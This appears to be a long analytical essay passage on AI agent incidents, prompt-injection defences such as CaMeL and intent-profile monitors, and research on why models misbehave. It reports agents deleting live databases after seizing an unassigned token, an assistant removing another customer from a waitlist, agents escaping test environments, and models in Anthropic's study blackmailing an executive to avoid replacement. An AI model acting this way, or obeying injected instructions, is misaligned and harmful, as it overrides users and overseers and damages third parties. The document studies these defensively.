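Crane and Railway disagree about how far a token's permissions could be restricted. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that tokens for a single workspace or project already existed, and that a project token could cover just one environment. He concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it far more access than the job required. Even by his account, the narrower tokens were mainly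 restricted in where they worked, while Crane also wanted to restrict what they could do there. A token for managing web addresses in the live environment might still have been able to delete the live data.

They also gave different accounts of the backups. Crane believed the agent had destroyed the recent ones, which Railway kept on the same volume, and he restored a three-month-old copy. Railway also held copies at another site, and Abdelwahab reports that it later recovered all the data. Crane wrote before the recovery, so Abdelwahab is the better source for how much data was lost in the end. Crane's account is still the better one for the task and the disruption. On Saturday morning, customers had arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

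Several ordinary limits would have prevented this. A token that could only manage web addresses could not have deleted the data. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the route the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay there. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, both routes would have needed the same protection.

None of these limits depends on why the agent deleted the volume. However, owners can rely on predictions about an agent's behaviour without noticing. An owner who expects an agent to use only the credentials it receives is making such a prediction, and it would have been wrong here, because the agent searched for a token. To avoid relying on that prediction, an insurance broker would have to find every password and token that the assistant could read on the office computers, and restrict or remove each one.

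A second deletion, in July, began when one database was mistaken for another. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault"; Antipov, 2026) retells a Reddit post by a developer who was rebuilding part of a personal website. The developer had connected an agent running Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own.

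The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, Prisma, the tool that carries out the command, empties and rebuilds a "shadow" database. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead of a disposable one. Prisma reset all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared because the outdated files it was rebuilding from did not include them. Backups saved part of the data, and the developer could restore most of the rest from other sources.

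The command's name, "migrate diff", sounds harmless, so an instruction not to delete anything might not have stopped the agent, and a person asked to approve the command might have agreed. Read-only access to the live database would have made the reset fail, whatever the command was called. The agent could then have made its corrections on a separate copy for the developer to review. Prisma's maker has chosen to remove the dangerous operations. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announces a version with no reset command and no shadow database. The post advertises a product, but the change is a good example of limiting what an agent can do without trying to predict what it will choose.

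### The lost television season

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reported that an agent with access to a production server had wiped a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated that explanation as disputed. The broadcaster, TV4, denied it (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*) and blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*). The season now needs a complete re-edit, which has delayed its premiere until 2027.

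TV4 had little obvious reason to blame people if a machine was at fault, so its denial is fairly credible. The case should probably not count as evidence about agents, and it makes little sense to ask what instructions the agent had. The case is still useful for comparing remedies. Either a working backup on another server or a rule that two people must approve the deletion of a finished edit would have saved the season, whether a person or an agent deleted it.

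### The gym's waiting list

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate responded the next day with advice that describes the removal as an unintended way of achieving what the user had asked for (ASD, 2026). The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

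ASD links the case to goal misalignment, specifically specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets its objective but conflicts with what the user meant. The database deletions differ because wiping the live data did not help PocketOS or the July developer. An agent that knew which data was live would have had no apparent reason to wipe it. Removing the other customer did help complete the user's task, so an agent might do it again even with better information.

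The permissions were different too. The user had to let the assistant change bookings because that was the job, but had no control over what the gym's server would accept. The gym controlled the server and could have made it reject early bookings and any change to another customer's entry. These are ordinary access-control rules, and writing them doesn't require knowing an agent's goal. ASD advises companies with online services to check their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly.

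The label "goal misalignment" therefore does not show that access control would have failed to protect the other customer. It is more useful for predicting what happens after the gym has fixed its server. An agent that tends to get its user a place by any available route might book every class in the week and cancel most of them at the last minute. If the gym lets customers book and cancel freely, each step is permitted, but other customers still lose their places. The gym can write a rule against this too, but it has to anticipate the behavior first, which is easier if it knows what the agent is trying to achieve.

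ASD also recommends that a person review what an agent does, particularly where other people are involved. This makes sense for deletions, because the owner of a database wants to keep it. But in the gym case, the reviewer would have been the person who wanted the place, and so might have had little reason to stop the agent.

One incident is not enough to establish the assistant's goal. ASD was responding to a news report from the day before, so its label is a classification, not the finding of an investigation. The assistant may tend to remove whatever keeps its user out of a class, it may have misread the waiting list, or its user may have told it to get a place by any means. Repeated trials on a copy of the booking system could help distinguish these explanations. If the assistant removed other customers only when this moved its user up the list, misreading would become much less likely.

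### Comparing the remedies

The table gives one effective limit for each case, and the knowledge that someone would have needed to choose it.

| Case | Limit | Necessary knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | A circuit stops the beam after one excessive pulse | Which doses injure people |
| Knight Capital | Trading stops at a fixed total | What the firm can afford to lose |
| PocketOS | The token can only manage web addresses | What the token is for |
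| July database | The agent can only read the live database | Which database is live |
| Television season | A tested backup exists on another server | Which files are irreplaceable |
| Gym, the removal | The server rejects changes to other people's entries | Who owns each entry |
| Gym, later shortcuts | Unclear | What the agent will try next |

Most of these limits were standard before the accidents, so the owners and suppliers did not need a new theory to choose them. Makers of radiotherapy machines had traditionally used hardware interlocks, and Saltzer and Schroeder had described least privilege in 1975. Hindsight does make the choice look easier than it was, because an analyst who knows how the harm happened can nearly always name a rule that would have blocked it.

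A more serious difficulty is that an agent, unlike the older machines, may look for a way around its limits, as the one at PocketOS apparently did when it searched for a token. When a circuit kept the Therac-25's beam off, the machine did not look for another way to turn it on. The limits in the table would work only if agents stayed within them, and TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that in 2026 agents under test at several leading developers reached systems outside their test environments.

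### What case reports leave out

Case reports do not give failure rates. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data-security products, including one for agents. The larger problem is that nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble over the same period. The 188 failures would be about one in five million tasks if agents completed a billion, but about one in 5,000 if they completed a million. The insurance broker could probably accept the first rate but not the second.

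Both figures also depend on the collection being complete. Leveson and Turner cite a study in which US government auditors found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. If Cyera's 188 cases were a similar share of all the cases in which agents did damage, the total would be more than 18,800.

The cases that become public are unlikely to be typical. In September, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* passed on a developer's report that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The story is hard to check because the developer has since deleted the Reddit post it was based on. A misleading letter about a lapsed insurance policy would attract far less attention, although such mistakes may cost a broker more in total.

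Accidents that a limit prevents are also rarely reported. If Railway's token had allowed fewer actions, the PocketOS agent would have received an error message, and Crane would have had nothing to report. Collections of accidents therefore contain many systems without adequate limits and few in which the limits worked, so they cannot be used to calculate how much a limit reduces the risk. The Therac-20 is a valuable exception because a physicist investigated why the machine kept blowing fuses, even though it had hurt nobody.

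Errors in early reports can also persist. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, records "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. Mallett (2026) mentions the recovery in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* but wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor. A researcher who counted incidents by severity or by company could repeat either mistake.

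The agent's own explanation is the most tempting evidence about its intent. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane presents this as a confession, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself.

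That caution is justified. By the time Crane asked, the model's input probably included the rules, the commands it had run and a question that implied something had gone wrong. A language model can write a plausible explanation from such material whether or not it describes what produced the earlier command. An investigator could test this by giving the same record to a different model and asking it to explain "its" mistake. If the second model wrote much the same confession, the first would add little to what the record already showed. An admission can still alert people to damage. In July, the developer learned from the agent's message that the data was gone.

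People investigating a machine can also settle on the wrong explanation. After the overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch in the Therac-25's turntable. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they improved the switches and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima developed burns that winter, the hospital's staff did not believe she had received an overdose, partly because of that figure. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position, which would have helped whether the switch or the software was to blame. AECL did not announce one until February 1987, after four more overdoses.

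## Experiments that restrict what a hijacked agent can do

Collections of accidents rarely include cases where a limit prevented harm, but experimenters can create such cases. They plant a hostile instruction in an email or a web page, let an agent read it, and count how often harm follows with and without a particular protection.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection resembles an older attack on websites. Suppose the broker's website finds a customer by pasting whatever surname a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a surname may get the database to carry it out. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands, and reliably prevent it with parameterised queries. These send the command and the surname separately, so the database never treats what the visitor typed as a command.

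In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why language models have no equivalent cure. A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training the model to favour the broker's words and putting markers around a stranger's email can make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither can rule it out. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview, and the recruiter's system follows the instruction.

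David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers could repair Hardy's compiler, which misused its authority on a customer's behalf, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and the damage. Designers should assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model can use its tools directly. They should limit those tools with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that applies fixed rules. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

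This argument denies that training can give a guarantee. It doesn't say how often attacks succeed, and the broker needs to know that too.

### How far training and filtering go

Some of the best evidence comes from a competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes in the UK and the US. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then hid it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks the agent for any urgent emails, and the hijacked agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

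The participants succeeded 8,648 times and hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the organisers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, but participants did not know which model they were attacking, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the ranking.

These rates understate how often the agents did harm, because a harmful action that the agent openly reported usually did not count. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining criteria in roughly half of those. But the attackers could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange, and they did not test attacks spread over several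 exchanges.

Better training clearly makes a difference, since attacks succeeded at very different rates against models of similar general ability. But successful attacks accumulated at a fairly steady pace throughout the competition, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. When the organisers tried the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, between 44% and 81% of them worked. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. This suggests that the models share a weakness, and the organisers call for protections in the design of the whole system.

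A low success rate per attempt can also be misleading if the attacker can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a separate Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The measured rates are lower, probably because almost all attacks fail on some tasks but succeed quickly on others. A 63% chance is still far too high for an inbox that anyone can write to. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need practice.

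Results from later in 2026 are mixed:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks in outside content succeeded more often, at average rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for the three GPT-5.6 models.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it covers. In separate tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, so resistance to strangers' instructions doesn't guarantee refusal of harmful orders from the user.
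- On a benchmark from October, *INFUSE* (2026), an AI judge found that 19.6% of attacked runs ended with a compromised agent, on average across models. A simpler automatic check put the figure at 15.4%.

These tests used different attacks and tasks, so we cannot use the rates to tell which model is safest or how quickly models have improved. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The Beam model is taking part in a further contest against agents in commercial use.

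Willison (2026) accepts that training has made prompt injection much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage. He was commenting on a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed. If those attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about one in 2,000, but only for attackers like those who had already tried. An attacker with a better method could succeed more often.

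Training agents on more attacks does not always help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a case where this made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. Counting those repeats as separate attacks is the same mistake as counting 10,000 trials as independent when they all come from 50 enquiries.

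Filters have similar limits. David C is wary of filters that look for known hostile phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) tested DataFilter, a more flexible filter that uses a model to remove hostile instructions. In simulations, it raised the share of malicious inputs that an agent fully refused from 44% to 66%. The remaining 34% still got at least a partial response.

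### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL (2025) on the assumption that some injections will fool the model. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split the work between two models, only one of which can direct the tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues describe and test the design in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026).

Suppose the broker asks the assistant to answer the latest email from a customer, Anna Lee. The work then proceeds as follows:

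1. A planning model reads the broker's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches Lee's latest email, extracts her question, looks up her policy, drafts an answer and sends it to the address in her customer record.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it fetches the email, it stores the text under a name, and the planning model never sees the contents.
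3. A second model reads the email and drafts the answer. It has no access to privileged tools, so an instruction in the email cannot make it send anything.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each piece of data came from. The draft answer, for example, depends on both the email and Lee's policy.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this record against a policy. For example, the policy may forbid sending anything derived from private data to a person who isn't authorised to read it.

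The first three steps set the agent's possible actions before it reads any untrusted text. If the email contains a request to send Lee's file to a stranger, the agent doesn't send it, because the program has no such step. The email can still influence choices that the program already allows. For example, if the program alerts the manager whenever a customer complains, a stranger can trigger the alert by complaining.

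The last two steps deal with attacks that leave the plan unchanged. Suppose the program sends the answer to the address given in the email instead of the one in Lee's record. A stranger then only has to supply an address. The agent still follows its plan exactly, so only a policy about the data can stop the message.

Planning in advance makes an agent complete fewer tasks. The planning model has to write instructions for handling a tool's output before it has seen any, so it needs an exact description of the format and cannot easily adapt to surprises. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks with five models of different ability. It lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. If this loss continues to shrink as models improve, the objection to CaMeL will weaken.

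### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues were mainly interested in systems where one agent delegates work to others. In one test, a user asked such a system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of the job applicants in a database where the researchers had planted an instruction. All three agents in the system ran under CaMeL, and the first two followed their original plans. But the coordinating agent included text from the database in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The third agent sent Julie the summary and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

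Every agent had followed a plan based on input it treated as trusted, yet the system leaked the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted text is vulnerable, because some user request will let that text shape another agent's plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and separate data. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

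They tried 949 attacked tasks with each model under each arrangement. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

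Two older models account for nearly all of the improvement in the average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt might still succeed. The zeros in the last column are more convincing because the interpreter's rule gives a reason to expect them. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion of the professional tasks by only 3.2 points more than CaMeL did on average, and by less than one point more for the two strongest models.

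None of these experiments used data policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues left them out because the results would have depended on which of the many possible policies they chose. That was sensible for their question, but it means the figures cover only the fixed plan.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on a set of attacks with its policy checks turned off, and in one category 138 of 141 attacks succeeded against one model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the share of tasks completed fell sharply. The results probably differ from Peters-Gill and colleagues' 0.2% because these attacks exploited data inside steps that the plan already contained. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports that a newer design, RANDORI, has near-perfect security and completes about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. If those results hold in ordinary offices, the trade-off between safety and usefulness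 is much less severe than it appeared with CaMeL.

### Does this message serve the request?

A few attacks kept succeeding against several of these designs. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill using the details in a document that the attacker has changed. The agent can identify the document as untrusted, but the user told it to take the payment details from there. A policy that forbids such payments would also stop the agent from paying honest bills. In another attack, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. CaMeL's planning model responded by writing a program that could call any tool, depending on what the file said. Although the plan was fixed in advance, whoever wrote the file could control which tools the agent used.

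*The LLMbda Calculus* describes such cases as the "semantic limit" of defences that track where information came from. In these cases, the defences lack information about what the user wanted. Four independently developed designs ran into much the same cases, so better tracking is unlikely to remove them.

The broker would face this problem with a request such as "send Lee's medical report to the specialist she names in her email". If Lee wrote the email, sending the report serves the request, even though the address came from outside the office. If someone has taken over her account, sending it is a leak. CaMeL can enforce a policy on which outside addresses are acceptable for which purposes, but a person who understands how claims work has to write that policy. Writing it means specifying the authorised purpose, which access control has always needed from the owner.

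### Purpose as a profile

Copty and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, use a language model to work out an agent's purpose from three kinds of document: the organisation's policies, a description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, the policies take priority over the role description, and the role description over the configuration. The result is an "intent profile" covering the agent's mission, the tasks it may perform, the tools it may use, the data it may handle and what it must refuse. The profile excludes the user's request, because a user can ask for something the agent was never meant to do.

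In their first experiment, a language model sorted 887 synthetic interactions into legitimate, out of scope, abusive and malicious. For example, a request for legal advice sent to a travel agent is out of scope but not an attack. The model's F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 45% over the four classes with the original documents and 79% with the profile. Most of that improvement came from organising the information, since the original documents had added only two points over having no documents.

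The second experiment used more than 10,000 recorded runs of agents under attack, and software checked whether each attack had succeeded. Copty and colleagues compared AlignmentCheck, which judges an agent's actions against the user's request, with a monitor that used the profile. Given one hijacked run and one harmless run at random, the profile monitor rated the hijacked run as more suspicious 94.9% of the time, and AlignmentCheck did so 90.9% of the time. But at the fixed threshold they tested, only 75.9% of the profile monitor's alarms were correct, compared with 95.9% for AlignmentCheck.

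That difference would matter more in an office than in the experiment, where nearly a quarter of the runs were successful attacks. The published figures imply that the profile monitor raised an alarm on about 9% of the harmless runs and AlignmentCheck on about 1.2%. At those rates, if the broker's assistant handled 50,000 enquiries a year and 50 of them hijacked it, the profile monitor would catch about 47 and raise roughly 4,500 false alarms, while AlignmentCheck would catch about 46 and raise 600. There could be fewer false alarms in practice, because almost all the harmless runs in the experiment were failed attacks and only 97 were ordinary work. A different threshold would also change these numbers.

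The third experiment simulated agents' responses. A profile-based filter produced the right response 85% of the time, averaged over the four classes, compared with 78% for DataFilter. Its lead was larger on out-of-scope requests, at 85% against 67%. On malicious inputs both filters scored 66%, so knowing the agent's wider purpose gave no extra protection against open attacks. The profile-based filter also reduced the share of legitimate requests that the simulated agent fully completed, from 97% with no filter to 91%.

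Copty and colleagues did not test what happens when the profile is wrong. They assume the documents are genuine, but not that the documents are complete or that the model interprets them correctly. A mistake could last a long time, because the model writes each agent's profile once and revises it only when the configuration or policies change.

Suppose the broker's documents include the statement that the assistant "shares what is needed to settle a claim", and the model infers that the assistant may send any claim document to any firm involved. The assistant could then send a medical report to a garage repairing a customer's car. All the protections use the same profile, so they would probably all accept the message, much like the student programs that failed together because the students shared a misconception. If the model instead leaves medical specialists out of the profile, the protections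 will block proper messages. Staff would soon notice those blocked messages, but nobody may notice that the garage received the medical report.

### Purpose as a manifest

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose an operating system built around declared purposes. An ordinary operating system gives a program general abilities, such as opening files and connecting to the internet, and then checks individual uses. In AgenticOS, each agent needs a manifest before it starts, listing what the agent may read, where its output may go, which websites and tools it may use, and which actions need a person's approval. The system then builds an environment that contains only the corresponding functions. If the manifest does not list internet access, the agent has no function for requesting it.

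Zhao and colleagues use "intent" in a modest sense. They assume that an attacker may have taken complete control of the agent, and they aim to make it hard for undeclared intentions to have any effect. This applies the principle of least privilege to tasks instead of files. They do not claim to understand what an agent is really trying to do, and point out that no general method can determine this for arbitrary programs. Their design goes further than a list of permissions by also looking for dangerous combinations of actions, such as fetching a document, summarising it and sending a message.

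AgenticOS is a conceptual design, and Zhao and colleagues report no measurements of its security or overhead. Their analysis assumes that the manifest comes from a trusted source. If the manifest is too broad, the system will build functions the agent doesn't need. Zhao and colleagues suggest observing an agent during development to help draft its manifest. This saves work, but if the agent already shares too much, that behavior would help determine what the manifest allows.

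### The case for judging actions alone

Other engineers would decide whether to allow an action without considering purpose. Brooker's gateway checks each tool call against fixed rules. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's, a principle that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

In the broker's office, an assistant that has just read Lee's email could then do only what Lee may do. It could look up her policy but not another customer's. It also couldn't pay a bill based on a supplier's document, because the supplier has no right to spend the broker's money. The rule would block the payment until a member of staff confirmed it, so a person rather than the software would decide what the user wanted.

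Such rules have an advantage over a language model that judges whether an action serves the agent's purpose, because the model has to read text the attacker may have written. Copty and colleagues' monitors receive the outputs of the agent's tools along with the profile, and any of those outputs may contain an injection. A hostile email might mislead the model into judging that a bad action serves the agent's purpose, but the email's wording can't change how a program compares an address with a customer record.

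Fixed rules cannot make some useful distinctions, however. Copty and colleagues give the example of a hostile email that arrives at two agents. A security agent may properly analyse it, while a travel agent has no reason to follow its instructions. The owner can partly allow for this by giving the two agents different tools. But restricting tools cannot separate a helpful reply to a customer from an out-of-scope one sent to the same address, and the profile helped most in such cases.

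The two approaches can work together if inferred purpose is used only to refuse actions. Fixed rules would first limit which actions are possible, and a profile-based judge could then block some of those but never permit others. If the judge infers the wrong purpose or an attacker manipulates it, the broker may block useful work or lose the extra protection, but the fixed limits still apply. A judge that can grant permissions is much more dangerous because its mistakes allow actions that the rules would have prevented.

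### If the planning model is the problem

These experiments support the case for limits fairly strongly when the attacker is an outsider. Training reduces the number of successful attacks, but people still broke every model in the competition. Fixing the plan in advance blocks a class of attacks without relying on the model's judgement, and data policies can block many of the rest. The engineer doesn't need to know why a model obeys a stranger's text, or what the stranger wants.

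The result is harder to extend to an agent whose own goals cause the harm, because CaMeL trusts the planning model. Suppose training has rewarded that model for closing enquiries quickly. The broker asks it to answer Lee, and it writes a program that attaches her full medical history in case she has further questions. No untrusted text has influenced the plan, so the agent passes the test for control of its actions and the measured rate of successful attacks stays at zero. A policy could still stop the file from going to a stranger, but it would probably not stop the assistant from sending too much of it to someone entitled to only part, such as a specialist who needs one report.

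Limits on recipients, spending or deletion would therefore also apply in this case, but separating trusted instructions from untrusted data helps only if the danger comes from the data. Without policies, CaMeL covers only the more lenient column in the earlier table of office assistants.

Experimenters could test the stricter case by giving CaMeL a planning model with a known unwanted tendency and measuring the harm under different policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues did not do this, and Copty and colleagues explicitly exclude models whose parameters an attacker has altered. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of agent security and examines more closely 22 that had released code, data or other materials. Those 22 mostly tested attacks on prompts, memory and tools, usually with a single agent. They focused less on harms that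 develop over a long time, and few tested defences against attackers who adapt.

The stricter test would also be harder to score. In a prompt-injection experiment, the researchers choose the attacker's aim, so they know which email or payment counts as a failure. They don't choose an unwanted goal that emerges from training, so they may not know which actions to check for. A benchmark that checks only for files sent to strangers would give the broker's assistant a perfect score even if the assistant sent every specialist far more than they needed.

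## Experiments on why AI systems misbehave

If the broker's assistant sends a specialist more of a file than the claim requires, the mail log records the message but not what the assistant would do with a different claim. To predict that, an engineer has to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. Several research groups have run such experiments on AI models, and the results help show when knowing the cause of misbehaviour makes it easier to fix or predict.

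### A test for intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turned an everyday idea of intention into a definition that experimenters can apply. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have removed its reason to act as it did. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would not water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, so its destruction is a side effect he does not intend.

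Let V(π) be the average value that an agent expects from its actual policy π, meaning its rule for choosing actions. The agent intends the outcome Y if there is some alternative policy π′ for which

V(π) ≤ V(π′ with Y assured).

Y may include several outcomes, because an agent can have several reasons for acting. It must not include any outcome that could be removed with the inequality still holding, because otherwise every side effect would count as intended.

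Suppose a stranger asks an office assistant for a customer's medical file, and training has left the assistant valuing only closed enquiries. Sending the file closes 90% of such enquiries and asking for proof of identity closes 40%, so the two actions are worth 0.9 and 0.4. If staff were going to close the same 90% whatever the assistant did, asking for proof would also be worth 0.9. The inequality then holds, so the assistant intends to close enquiries. If instead the only certainty were that the customer would lose her privacy in some other way, asking for proof would still be worth 0.4. The inequality then fails, so her loss of privacy is a side-effect, like Alice's car.

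Engineers usually cannot read such values off a language model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the tester holds an outcome fixed and checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that makes the best choice in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. The table applies this test to two of the earlier explanations for the lost file, assuming that the stranger's address differs from the customer's by one letter.

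| Change to the trial | Assistant that confused two people | Assistant that values closed enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Staff will close the enquiry anyway | Still sends the file | Stops sending it |
| The customer already has the file | Stops sending it | Still sends it |
| The records mark the address as a stranger's | Stops sending it | Still sends it |

The remedy depends on the explanation. Better address checks would help the confused assistant. The other assistant needs either a harmless way to close enquiries, such as a link to a page that only the customer can open, or retraining by its supplier.

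The test needs data that ordinary logs don't contain, because logs show only what the assistant did in situations that arose. The engineer needs a copy of the office in which she can hold one outcome fixed and leave everything else alone. She has to run each version many times because the model's choices vary. She also needs misbehaviour that she can reproduce. If the assistant misdirects one file in 20,000, then by the rule of three she needs about 60,000 trials in the changed office, with no file misdirected, to show that the rate has fallen. Ward and colleagues add that testing every combination of outcomes is infeasible, and that the tester and the agent must have the same picture of the situation.

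Telling a model that an outcome is assured may also give it other information. In one trial, GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how. The added sentence probably alerted GPT-4 to the danger, but the test, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him.

The method works better in the video game CoinRun, where earlier researchers had trained an agent on levels with a coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. Its good training scores were equally consistent with a goal of getting the coin or of reaching the end, so more tests on the same levels would not have shown which goal it had. An agent trained with coins in many places did learn to collect them. In this case, identifying the goal improved the prediction and suggested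 the remedy.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in simulated companies, with access to company email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic reported, in a passage that Willison quotes, that models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaks when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Fortune (2025) gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the models could kill the executive by cancelling a life-saving emergency alert.

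The researchers varied the pressures on the models. According to The Jerusalem Post, misconduct was most likely when a model faced replacement or a direct conflict between goals, such as when the company's new plans conflicted with the model's assigned task. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. That suggests the test may have understated the danger. But the researchers did not control what the model concluded in each run, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

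Access control would have helped little here because the agent's job included sending email to staff. Anthropic therefore had a practical reason to find the cause.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the misbehaviour. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded it by accident, or training in other skills might have encouraged it. The third possibility was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. A model acting as an agent would then fall back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

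They concluded that this gap was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had dropped the character that safety training gave it. Further training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement also lasted through later training by trial and error, which would probably have undone it if such training had caused the problem.

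The team then compared remedies, using the average rate of misconduct over three tests:

- Training on about 10,000 examples similar to the tests, in which the assistant simply behaved well, lowered the rate from 22% to 15%.
- With examples in which the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.
- A much larger set of those examples brought it down to about 1%.
- A different set, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant advised them, achieved the same with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

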